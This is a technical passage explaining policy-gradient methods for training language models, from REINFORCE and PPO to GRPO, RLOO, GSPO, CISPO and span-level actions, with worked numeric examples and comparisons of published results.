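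Most of the evidence for dropping the KL penalty comes from tasks with verifiable rewards. *GLM-5* removed it from reasoning training to speed up improvement, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. The Olmo developers removed it from training that included chat, and report that this did not cause instability or over-optimisation of the reward. But only about a fifth of the prompts for their reasoning model were general chat, and the judge had a reference answer for some of those. So the result does not show that a policy could do without the penalty if its only reward came from a judge with no reference answers.

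KL divergence is also used in the final stage of training GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, where the model learns to match earlier or specialised versions of itself, called teachers. In GLM-5, each token's advantage is log π_teacher − log π, which is the k1 penalty with a teacher in place of the reference model. The DeepSeek-V4 team found that such single-token estimates made training noisy and often unstable, so they instead compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens at every position.

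## Policy-gradient updates, from REINFORCE to clipped ratios

Policy-gradient methods sample actions, estimate how much better or worse than expected each action turned out (its advantage), and raise or lower the action's log-probability accordingly. REINFORCE, advantage actor-critic, TRPO and PPO all do this. They differ in how they estimate the advantage and in how they stop one batch of data from changing the policy too much.

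### Deriving the gradient

For a prompt x, training tries to maximise the average score of the policy's responses:

J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), summed over every possible response y.

The policy's weights change the probabilities π(y|x). They do not change r(x, y), because a given text gets the same score whatever the chance of the policy writing it. The gradient is therefore

∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y|x).

This sum has far too many terms to compute. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy writes:

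∇J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) = average of r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x).

A trainer can estimate that average from a few samples. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability.

The reward model's score is only a multiplier in the update, so no gradient passes through the reward model, and the same update also works with verifiable rewards. In a game, the probability of a trajectory also depends on how the game's state changes after each action. Lambert shows that the terms for these changes drop out of the gradient because they do not contain the policy's weights, so the policy can learn without a model of the game.

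The KL penalty depends on the policy's weights, but the extra gradient from this dependence averages to zero, as it did with k1 in the loss. Training code can therefore treat the penalty as a fixed number too.

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the update for each token needs to include only the return from that token onward. Leaving out the earlier rewards removes noise from the gradient estimate without changing its average.

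### What one update does to the logits

For a softmax policy, the log-probability of the chosen action a is

log π(a|s) = z_a − log Σ exp(z_b), summed over the possible actions b.

Differentiating this gives the logit gradient used earlier in the temperature and truncation examples. With a step size α and an advantage A, each logit changes by

Δz_k = α A (1 if chosen, else 0, minus π(k|s)).

In the reply to the professor, "sorry", "afraid" and "late" have probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Suppose the sampler draws "afraid", the advantage is +1 and the step size is 0.5.

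| Token | Old probability | Change in logit | New probability | Ratio of new to old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorry | 0.659 | −0.330 | 0.514 | 0.78 |
| afraid | 0.242 | +0.379 | 0.384 | 1.58 |
| late | 0.099 | −0.049 | 0.102 | 1.03 |

"Late" becomes slightly more likely even though its logit falls, because the logit for "sorry" falls much further. An advantage of −1 would reverse all three logit changes. The probability of "afraid" would fall to 0.140, a ratio of 0.58, and that of "sorry" would rise to 0.773, even though the sample contained no evidence about "sorry".

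A real update changes the network's weights, so it also moves the logits in other contexts. The arithmetic shows only which way the gradient pushes the logits at this one position.

### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

A baseline b is a number that the trainer subtracts from the return before the update. If b does not depend on the action, its average contribution is

Σ π(a|s) b ∇log π(a|s) = b Σ ∇π(a|s) = b ∇1 = 0,

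because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

The benefit is less noise. Suppose replies that continue with "sorry", "afraid" and "late" score 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5. The average score is 1.643. The last two columns show the gradient on the logit for "afraid", depending on which token the sampler draws:

| Token drawn | Score | Without a baseline | With a baseline of 1.643 |
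|---|---|---|---|
| sorry | 1.5 | −0.363 | +0.035 |
| afraid | 2.5 | +1.895 | +0.650 |
| late | 0.5 | −0.121 | +0.277 |
| Average | 1.643 | +0.207 | +0.207 |

"Afraid" is the best choice, and with the baseline every draw raises its logit. Without the baseline, about three draws in four lower it, and training relies on occasional large increases to make up for them. The baseline reduces the standard deviation of the gradient from 0.96 to 0.26.

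The average gradient on the logit, 0.207, is the probability of "afraid" times its advantage (0.242 × 0.857). A token with the same advantage and a probability of 0.001 would have an average gradient of only about 0.001, so the logits of rare tokens change slowly under any of these methods.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove that a baseline may depend on the state and on everything sampled before the action. GRPO breaks this rule slightly, because its group average includes the score of the response being judged. If two replies score 1.5 and 0.5, subtracting the group average gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. RLOO uses only the other response as the baseline and gives +1 and −1. Lambert shows that for a group of G responses the two always differ by a factor of G/(G − 1), so including a response's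 own score only shrinks the update. (GRPO normally also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes the relative weight of different prompts.)

### From REINFORCE to advantage actor-critic

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the simplest of these methods. It changes the weights by

Δθ = α (G − b) ∇log π(a|s),

where θ stands for the weights and G is the return that followed the action. The return is correct on average, but it also depends on all the later actions. A good move in Pong may get a low return because the policy missed the ball 50 frames later.

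Advantage actor-critic uses a critic's prediction V(s) as the baseline. It also uses the critic to cut the return short. The program runs the policy for n steps, adds up the rewards it received, and lets the critic predict the rest:

A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀).

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.4 for a frame of Pong and 0.6 for the frame five steps later, and neither player scores in between. With γ at 0.99, the advantage is 0.99⁵ × 0.6 − 0.4, or about 0.17. The policy gets credit for moving into a better position before either player scores.

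Mnih and colleagues ran many copies of the game at once and let each copy update the shared weights as soon as it was ready. Running copies in parallel stabilised training, and the method beat the best earlier Atari results in half the training time, using a single multi-core processor instead of a graphics chip. A2C, the version used in the 2017 preference experiments, waits for all the copies to finish and then makes one update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that A2C performed as well as the asynchronous version or better.

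### Generalised advantage estimation

With a short cut-off, the advantage depends heavily on the critic's predictions, which may be wrong. With a long one, it depends on many random actions. Generalised advantage estimation averages over all cut-offs. It starts from the one-step error

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which measures how much the outlook improved after one action. The advantage is a weighted sum of this error and all later ones:

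A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage is the one-step error. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(s_t).

Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 after "Dear Professor,", 1.2 after an apology and 0.9 after an excuse, and the finished reply scores 1.5. Treating each part of the reply as one action, with γ at 1 and no KL penalty, gives these advantages:

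| Part of the reply | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Excuse | −0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Remainder | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The excuse lowers the critic's prediction, so an update with λ = 0 makes the excuse less likely. An update with λ = 1 makes it more likely, because the reply scored higher than the critic had predicted before the excuse. Updates with λ = 0 are correct and have little noise if the critic is accurate, but they are biased if it is not.

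Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias a more serious problem than noise. More samples reduce noise, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor policy however many samples the trainer collects. Lowering either γ or λ also reduces noise. Lowering γ introduces bias even when the critic is perfect, whereas lowering λ does so only when the critic is wrong. This probably explains why the best λ was much lower than the best γ in their experiments on simulated robots.

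Lambert gives 0.95 as a common setting of λ for language models. With this setting, the final score of a long response has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier. Nearly all of that token's advantage comes from changes in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. If the critic cannot judge individual steps, those changes are a poor guide.

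### TRPO's limit on each update

The gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights, but not how far they can safely move. A small change in the weights can cause a large change in the probabilities, and if the policy becomes much worse, it collects worse data for the next update. TRPO limits the change in the probabilities directly.

It maximises the average of ρA over the actions in the batch, where ρ is the importance ratio:

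ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s).

Here π_old is the policy that collected the data. Weighting by ρ converts an average over the old policy's actions into an average over the new policy's actions in the same states. Before the update, ρ is 1 everywhere, and the gradient of ρA is the ordinary policy gradient. The approximation gets worse as the policies move apart, because the new policy would reach different states and ρ doesn't correct for that.

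*Trust Region Policy Optimization* proves that the true improvement is at least the improvement in this objective minus a penalty. The penalty is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, multiplied by

C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the largest advantage. With γ at 0.99, C is about 40,000 times ε, so an algorithm that used this penalty would take tiny steps. TRPO instead requires the average divergence KL(π_old ‖ π) to stay below a limit, which was 0.01 in the paper's experiments. It estimates the best direction from the curvature of the KL divergence, then searches along that direction for a suitable step.

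In the example with "afraid", the update with a step of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.049, about five times this limit. A step of about 0.23 would reduce the divergence to 0.01 and raise the probability of "afraid" to 0.30 instead of 0.38. TRPO averages the divergence over many states, so it could allow a larger change in any one state.

TRPO learned hopping and walking gaits on simulated robots. A similar method that used a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit failed to produce gaits that moved forward, even after the researchers tuned its step size.

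TRPO limits each update separately, so a policy could stay within the limit at every update and still end up far from where it started. The KL penalty in RLHF measures the policy's distance from the frozen reference model, so it includes all the movement since the start of training.

### How PPO clips the ratio

TRPO is complicated to implement, and it does not work with dropout or with weights that the policy and the critic share. PPO replaces the limit with a change to the objective, so that ordinary gradient descent can optimise it. For each action, PPO maximises

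min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip() holds the ratio between the two bounds. (This ε is a chosen setting, usually 0.2, and has nothing to do with the ε in TRPO's proof.)

Suppose a first update has changed the probability of "afraid", and the trainer is about to make another update on the same batch. With ε at 0.2, there are four cases outside the bounds:

| Ratio | Advantage | ρA | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
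|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | +1 | 1.58 | 1.20 | 1.20 | None |
| 1.58 | −1 | −1.58 | −1.20 | −1.58 | Lowers the probability |
| 0.58 | +1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.58 | Raises the probability |
| 0.58 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.80 | −0.80 | None |

The gradient is zero only when the probability has already moved past the bound in the direction the advantage favours. If it has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains nonzero and can correct it. A token with a negative advantage can reach a ratio of 1.58 because updates on other tokens change the same weights.

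Ratios can move outside the bounds despite clipping. Every ratio is 1 when the first update on a batch begins, so clipping does not limit that update, which can take the ratio for "afraid" to 1.58. After that, clipping stops this sample from raising the ratio further, but it does not pull the ratio back to 1.2.

Clipping has no effect if the trainer makes only one update per batch. Lambert notes that single updates are common with language models. Tülu 3, an open model family, used four passes over each batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions but only one for its 405-billion-parameter version, to keep training stable.

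Within the clipping bounds, the gradient of ρA is ρA∇log π, so the ratio also scales the update. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) argues that this favours the wrong tokens. Among tokens with a positive advantage, those that have become more likely get larger updates and those that have become less likely get smaller ones, which can become self-reinforcing. But the ratio also corrects for using old data, so removing it would stop this feedback loop but bias the average gradient.

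Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
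| Best adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |

The score without clipping is so low partly because the policy became much worse than a random one on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest in 30, but ACER, an actor-critic method that reuses stored experience, had the best final score in 28, compared with PPO's 19. The robot policies had two layers of 64 units and began with random weights, so the tests show little about how much a pretrained language model needs clipping.

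PPO for language models usually normalises the advantages as well. OpenAI's 2019 code shifts and scales them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each minibatch. This keeps the size of the update steady when the scale of the rewards changes. It also gives some tokens a negative advantage even if every response did better than the critic expected.

### Rare and common tokens under a fixed ratio

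A bound on the ratio allows only a very small increase in the probability of a rare token. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With ε at 0.2, the gradient for the first disappears once its probability reaches 0.012. The bound for the second is 1.08, so its probability can rise to 1 without clipping, as can that of any token that starts above 0.833.

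Two 20% changes in the probability ratio can produce very different KL divergences. If all other tokens are grouped together, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012 gives a divergence of about 0.0002, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.72 gives about 0.098, more than 500 times as much. PPO's clip is therefore a crude substitute for TRPO's KL limit when probabilities differ as widely as they do in a language model.

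DAPO trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, making 16 updates per batch. The model's entropy fell quickly, and the responses within many groups became nearly identical. Tokens clipped at the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2, which is consistent with the bound limiting how much unlikely tokens could gain in probability. DAPO raised the upper bound to 1.28 but left the lower one at 0.8, because a looser lower bound would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

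The new bound lets a token's probability rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch, instead of to 0.012. If every batch raised the probability exactly to the bound, it would reach 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. In practice it would take longer, because the sampler would seldom draw the token at first.

Asymmetric clipping raised the entropy, and accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 36% to 38%. This was a small part of the rise from 30% to 50% with DAPO's full set of changes. DAPO added the changes one after another, so clipping's measured contribution could have been different in another order.

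Other methods adjust the bound to the token. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026) widens it for tokens with a low current probability and narrows it for common ones. The method is particularly conservative about penalising common tokens, because softmax redistributes the lost probability to other tokens that may be no better. DPPO, another 2026 method that Lambert lists, measures how much probability has moved instead of the ratio, and drops a token's gradient when the change exceeds 0.2. This gives a token with a probability of 0.01 far more room to rise than a ratio bound does.

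### Clipping the weight instead of the update

CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), keeps the gradient for every token. MiniMax found that some tokens tended to have high ratios during updates, so PPO's clip dropped them. Lambert gives the example of important reasoning steps to which the model at first assigns a low probability. CISPO maximises

ρ̂ A log π(a|s),

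where ρ̂ is the clipped ratio. The trainer treats ρ̂ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, which is therefore ρ̂A∇log π. The clip can make a token's update smaller, but it can't remove it.

The token "afraid" has a ratio of 1.58 and an advantage of +1, so PPO gives it no gradient. CISPO gives it a weight of 1.58, which is below the upper limit of 2 that Lambert lists. Another step of 0.5 would raise its probability from 0.384 to about 0.59. CISPO therefore limits how much one token can contribute to an update, but not how far repeated updates on the same batch can move the policy.

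CISPO also differs from PPO when a token with a negative advantage has become much more likely. If the ratio is 10, PPO weights the token's update by 10, and one such token can dominate the batch. CISPO would cap the weight at 2. Some PPO implementations add another clip for this case, which removes the gradient when the ratio exceeds 3. Capping the weight biases the average gradient, but it prevents the extreme updates that cause the most noise.

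*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still uses CISPO, with an upper limit on the weight and a lower limit of zero. If an action's probability has fallen almost to zero under the current policy, that action has almost no effect on the update. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues, in which CISPO reached the best final performance among recent algorithms for language models. Most of this evidence comes from reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, where long responses and repeated updates make clipping matter more than it usually does in preference training.

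### How the optimiser changes the ratios

The size of a ratio also depends on the optimiser, the part of the training program that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. To measure the effect of the larger early steps that PyTorch's Adam takes, Hugging Face recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's 2019 code, then trained on them with different versions of Adam. The table shows the results after two passes over the data:

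| | Original TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |

PyTorch's version caused about 4.4 times as much clipping as the original code. Its largest ratio was far above 1.2, which confirms that clipping does not keep ratios within the bounds.

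The difference comes from the small stabilising constant mentioned earlier. Adam adds this constant to a measure of each weight's recent gradient size, then divides the weight's average gradient by the sum. With Adam's usual settings, the constant has about 32 times as much effect on the first update in TensorFlow as in PyTorch, though this gap shrinks as training goes on. If a weight's gradient and the constant are both 0.00001, PyTorch's first step is about 16 times as large as TensorFlow's. For a weight with a much larger gradient, the two steps are almost the same.

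The smallest GPT-2 model performed about equally well with either version, so the jump in KL divergence described earlier was mainly a problem for the larger model. The same PPO settings can therefore be safe with one library and too aggressive with another.

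## Treating a token, a span or a whole response as the action

A language model always samples one token at a time, but the training algorithm can treat each token, a span of tokens or the whole response as one action. The network is the same in each case, but the choice changes what the baseline predicts, which probabilities go into the importance ratio, and how much credit each token gets.

### The same response under three definitions

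The probability of a group of tokens is the product of their individual probabilities, so a token-level policy gives a probability to every span and every response. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the return is the same whether the actions are single tokens or groups of tokens, provided the rewards and stopping rules match and the discount factor is 1.

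| Action | Baseline | Importance ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A critic's prediction before each token | One per token | Can differ from token to token |
| Span | A critic's prediction for each span | One per span | The same within a span |
| Response | One number for each response | One per response | The same for every token |

Many algorithms mix these rows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that GRPO computes one advantage for the whole response and copies it to every token. GRPO still computes a separate ratio for each token.

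The definitions can produce nearly the same update, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In the earlier example, the response ", he would" had a total reward of 0.361, including the KL penalties. If the whole response is one action, all three tokens get 0.361. If each token is an action, they get their separate returns of 0.361, 0.311 and 0.305. The two updates are the same on average. Larger differences appear when the trainer adds a critic or makes several updates on one batch.

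### The case for one action per response

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF does not need to treat each token as an action. A language model's next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, and the reward model scores only the finished response, whereas a game can change in ways the player doesn't control and award points along the way. The whole response can therefore be treated as a single action with a single score, which researchers call a bandit problem. This approach needs no critic because it has no partial responses to evaluate.

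Their preferred method is leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO). The policy generates k responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average score of the others. With two responses, the update raises the log-probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their scores.

The researchers tested this on Reddit summaries (the TL;DR dataset, with about 93,000 human comparisons) and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH, with about 112,000). They used a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy for both tasks and also a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy for the dialogues.

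The first experiments tested PPO's components separately. Reward rose with each increase in λ, from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1, so the setting with the most variance and the least bias did best. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly improved the results. The trainer made only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy had little chance to move far from the one that had generated the responses.

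GPT-4 then compared responses from each trained policy with reference summaries or with the dialogue replies that people had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won:

| Method | Action | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | Response | Average of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | Response | The other score | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
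| REINFORCE | Response | Running average of all scores | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient, λ = 1, no clipping | Token | Critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but little of that lead comes from the definition of an action. The closest test of the definition compares REINFORCE with the token-level policy gradient. They differ by only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, and they also use different baselines. Simplifying PPO to the plain policy gradient gained 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points without changing the action. Replacing the running-average baseline with a group of four responses gained 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8 points, but the larger group also gave the policy more text to learn from at each step.

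Ahmadian and colleagues also compared RLOO with RAFT, which samples the same number of responses but trains only on the highest-scoring one. With four responses, RAFT won 73.2%, 42.1% and 63.3% of its comparisons. When they added large random errors to the scores, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's. An error can change which response RAFT selects, whereas RLOO still learns from the rest of the group.

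### Whether PPO got a fair test

PPO's worst result, with Llama on the dialogues, looks like a training failure. The PPO policy's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses and 39.1 for the plain policy gradient. GPT-4 judged which reply was more helpful, and it is hard to give much help in so few tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, a narrow search given that they describe PPO as sensitive to its settings.

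Other comparisons showed no such gap. Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same summarisation dataset. Its average reward-model score was 0.81 with RLOO and 0.83 with PPO, up from −0.64 before reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) reports that RLOO was competitive with PPO in win rate, ran two to three times as fast and used about 50% to 70% less graphics memory.

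PPO can also work well with Pythia on this dataset. Hugging Face and its collaborators reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work with Pythia models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* adds that results usually vary more between preference datasets than between algorithms.

Together, these results suggest that RLOO performs about as well as PPO on short responses while using fewer computing resources. They do not show that the 32-point advantage in the Llama experiment is typical.

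### Leave-one-out and GRPO on four scores

Suppose the policy generates four replies to the professor, and the reward model scores them 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Lambert's code computes each reply's leave-one-out baseline by subtracting its score from the group's total and dividing by the number of other replies. For the highest-scoring reply, the baseline is (4 − 2.5) / 3, or 0.5. GRPO subtracts the group average, 1, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, 1.12.

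| Score | Leave-one-out baseline | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.50 | +2.00 | +1.34 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | +0.67 | +0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | −0.67 | −0.45 |
| −0.5 | 1.50 | −2.00 | −1.34 |

*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) gives both gradients, which differ only in this multiplier. Within one group, the two sets of advantages are proportional, so the choice matters only when a batch contains several prompts.

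If the scores for another prompt are 1.15, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.85, the leave-one-out advantages are ten times smaller, from +0.20 to −0.20, but the GRPO advantages are still +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of people would prefer the higher-scoring reply, while a gap of 0.1 means about 52%. GRPO therefore gives as much weight to a near-tie as to a clear preference, even though much of the score difference in a near-tie may be reward model error.

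Dividing by the standard deviation also affects verifiable rewards. The standard deviation is 0.5 when four of eight answers to a prompt are correct and 0.33 when seven are, so the division raises the second prompt's weight relative to the first by a factor of about 1.5. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, removes the division for this reason. The argument for keeping it is that a reward model's scores may differ in scale between prompts.

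The other dispute is about response length. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over the responses. Suppose two bad responses, one of 50 tokens and one of 500, each have an advantage of −1.34. Each token gets a weight of −0.027 in the short response and −0.0027 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the tokens of a long bad response less than those of a short one, which can lead to longer bad responses. Among good responses, training reinforces the tokens of short ones more.

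The exact policy gradient does not divide by response length. DAPO averages over all the tokens in a batch, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. Both give the tokens in the two replies equal weight, but the 500-token reply contributes ten times as many terms to the update as the 50-token one, and a few very long responses can dominate a batch.

### One ratio for the whole response

GRPO computes one advantage for the whole response but clips each token separately. Zheng, Liu and colleagues object to this mismatch in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), on the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Their algorithm, GSPO, gives the whole response one ratio and applies PPO's clipping rule to that ratio.

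The exact ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios, so it can become extreme even when each token's probability has changed only a little. For example, if the token ratios alternate between 1.10 and 0.92, both well inside PPO's usual bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, each pair multiplies the product by 1.012.

| Tokens in the response | Product of the ratios | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.006 |
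| 100 | 1.82 | 1.006 |
| 1,000 | 389 | 1.006 |

GSPO uses the geometric mean:

s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T)^(1/T),

where ρ_t is the ratio for token t and T is the number of tokens. This is the same as averaging the changes in log-probability and then exponentiating. The gradient gives every token in a response the same weight, s times the advantage divided by T, so GSPO keeps the length division that critics of GRPO want to remove. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) is a later attempt to control how response length changes during this kind of training.

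Averaging brings the ratios so close to 1 that GSPO needs much tighter bounds. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004. If the response in the example had a positive advantage, its ratio of 1.006 would remove the whole response from the update. These bounds still allow large changes in a response's probability. At the upper bound, a 1,000-token response is about 1.5 times as likely as before, and a 10,000-token response is about 55 times as likely.

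The theoretical argument for GSPO is weaker than the practical one. Zheng and colleagues say that importance ratios work only when averaged over many samples, whereas GRPO draws a single token at each position. But GSPO also draws each response only once, and both methods average over a batch. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and noise. Token ratios ignore changes in the probability of the preceding text, so they are biased but have little noise. The full product of the token ratios is unbiased but very noisy. GSPO's geometric mean reduces the noise but is also biased.

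Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, splitting each batch into four updates. GSPO reached higher training reward than GRPO for the same computation, and scored higher on AIME mathematics problems and two programming benchmarks. Clipping removed about 100 times as large a share of tokens under GSPO as under GRPO. They conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are so noisy that GSPO can get a better signal even while discarding more data. They also wanted to avoid the unstable token ratios that expert routing causes in models like this one.

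The scores came from a verifier, so the experiment does not show whether GSPO helps with a learned reward. A response-level ratio also does not help identify which part of a response was good. For tasks with several turns, Zheng and colleagues offer GSPO-token, a version that keeps the shared ratio but allows a different advantage for each token.

### Combining token and response ratios

Dropping a whole response can waste useful tokens. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO's shared ratio obscures differences between tokens, and that its tight clipping can slow learning. The paper therefore combines token-level and sequence-level ratios.

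Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization (GMPO) clips each token's ratio first and then takes the geometric mean. An extreme token loses its own gradient, but the rest of the response stays in the update. Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO) works with separate token ratios and replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve. Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026), in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization*, combine the two ideas. Their best version, SSPO, multiplies each token's gradient by

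w = 1 / (1 + (log ρ / τ)²),

where τ controls how quickly the weight falls. A ratio of 1 gives full weight. PPO's clipping removed the gradient for "afraid" at a ratio of 1.58. With τ at 0.2, w is about 0.16 at that ratio, so the token keeps a small part of its influence. The geometric mean of the softened ratios then scales the whole response.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards:

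| Method | How it combines tokens | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Separate ratios, clipped | 84.5% | 64.2% | 10.0% |
| SAPO | Separate ratios, softened | 82.8% | 58.6% | 10.0% |
| GMPO | Geometric mean of clipped ratios | 88.8% | 65.0% | 13.3% |
| SSPO | Geometric mean of softened ratios | 91.6% | 66.6% | 20.0% |

The SSPO row shows the best result from five curves, and its lead over GMPO on AIME is two problems out of 30. The evidence for the geometric mean is strongest on GSM8K, where GMPO and all five SSPO versions beat both methods with separate ratios. On MATH-500, one SSPO version scored slightly below GRPO. A second comparison in the paper includes GSPO and larger models, but the limitations section describes it as "a calibrated transfer study rather than completed training on all settings", so those scores are not reliable evidence about GSPO.

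### Spans of tokens as actions

Chai and colleagues tested spans with a learned reward in their method, MA-RLHF, which normally groups every five tokens into one "macro action". It adds up the token rewards in each span and averages the critic's predictions over it. It then computes advantages from span to span and gives each span's advantage to all its tokens.

Using spans as actions leaves far fewer steps between early tokens and the final score. One hundred tokens make 20 spans of five, so with λ at 0.95, the score's weight in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier rises from 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) to 36% (0.95²⁰). Token-level PPO would get almost the same weight (37%) with λ at 0.99. Chai and colleagues used 0.95 for both methods, so part of the gain may come from giving the score more weight in early tokens' advantages, which token-level PPO could also do with a higher λ.

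They reported these results for Gemma models, with human judges comparing 50 pairs of responses in each case:

| Task and model size | PPO score | Span score | Human win rate for spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2 billion | 0.84 | 1.41 | 74% |
| Summaries, 7 billion | 1.90 | 2.47 | 69% |
| Dialogues, 2 billion | 1.31 | 1.55 | 52% |
| Dialogues, 7 billion | 1.05 | 1.24 | 56% |

On summaries, the smaller model needed 1,700 updates with spans to reach the score that PPO reached after 3,700. The human evidence is convincing for summaries but weak for dialogues, where the 52% result represents only 26 of 50 pairs. On the third task, question answering, the scores hardly changed, and the policies began repeating tokens, which inflated their reward. Training the larger summary model with spans was also unstable until the researchers cut the weight of its KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.01. If the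 PPO run kept the higher weight, the weaker penalty may explain part of the difference in scores.

The best span length depended on the task and the judge. For summaries, treating the whole response as one span gave the highest reward-model score, while spans of five tokens rated best when GPT-4 was the judge. For dialogues, spans of ten scored highest. RLOO also treats the whole summary as one action, yet it scored 0.81 in the same paper, compared with 1.41 for spans of five, so the definition of the action cannot explain the whole gain.

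The paper's equations also give each span a single ratio, the product of its token ratios, but the code in its appendix clips each token's ratio separately. If the experiments used that code, they tested the effect of sharing credit among the tokens in a span, not the effect of sharing a ratio.

*Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPO, which changes the ratio at each position to cover the next K tokens. MPO uses a weighted geometric mean of the token ratios because a plain product varied too much and caused heavy clipping. On the HumanEval programming test, PPO solved 59.8% of problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and MPO solved 64.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80.5% and 84.1%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these gains amount to seven and six problems.

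The best settings on the harder mathematics benchmark are still close to token-level training. With K at 5, the first token gets about 82% of the weight and the other four share the rest. Accuracy on that benchmark was 77.1% with K at 2, 75.3% at 3 and 78.9% at 5, so it did not rise steadily with block length.

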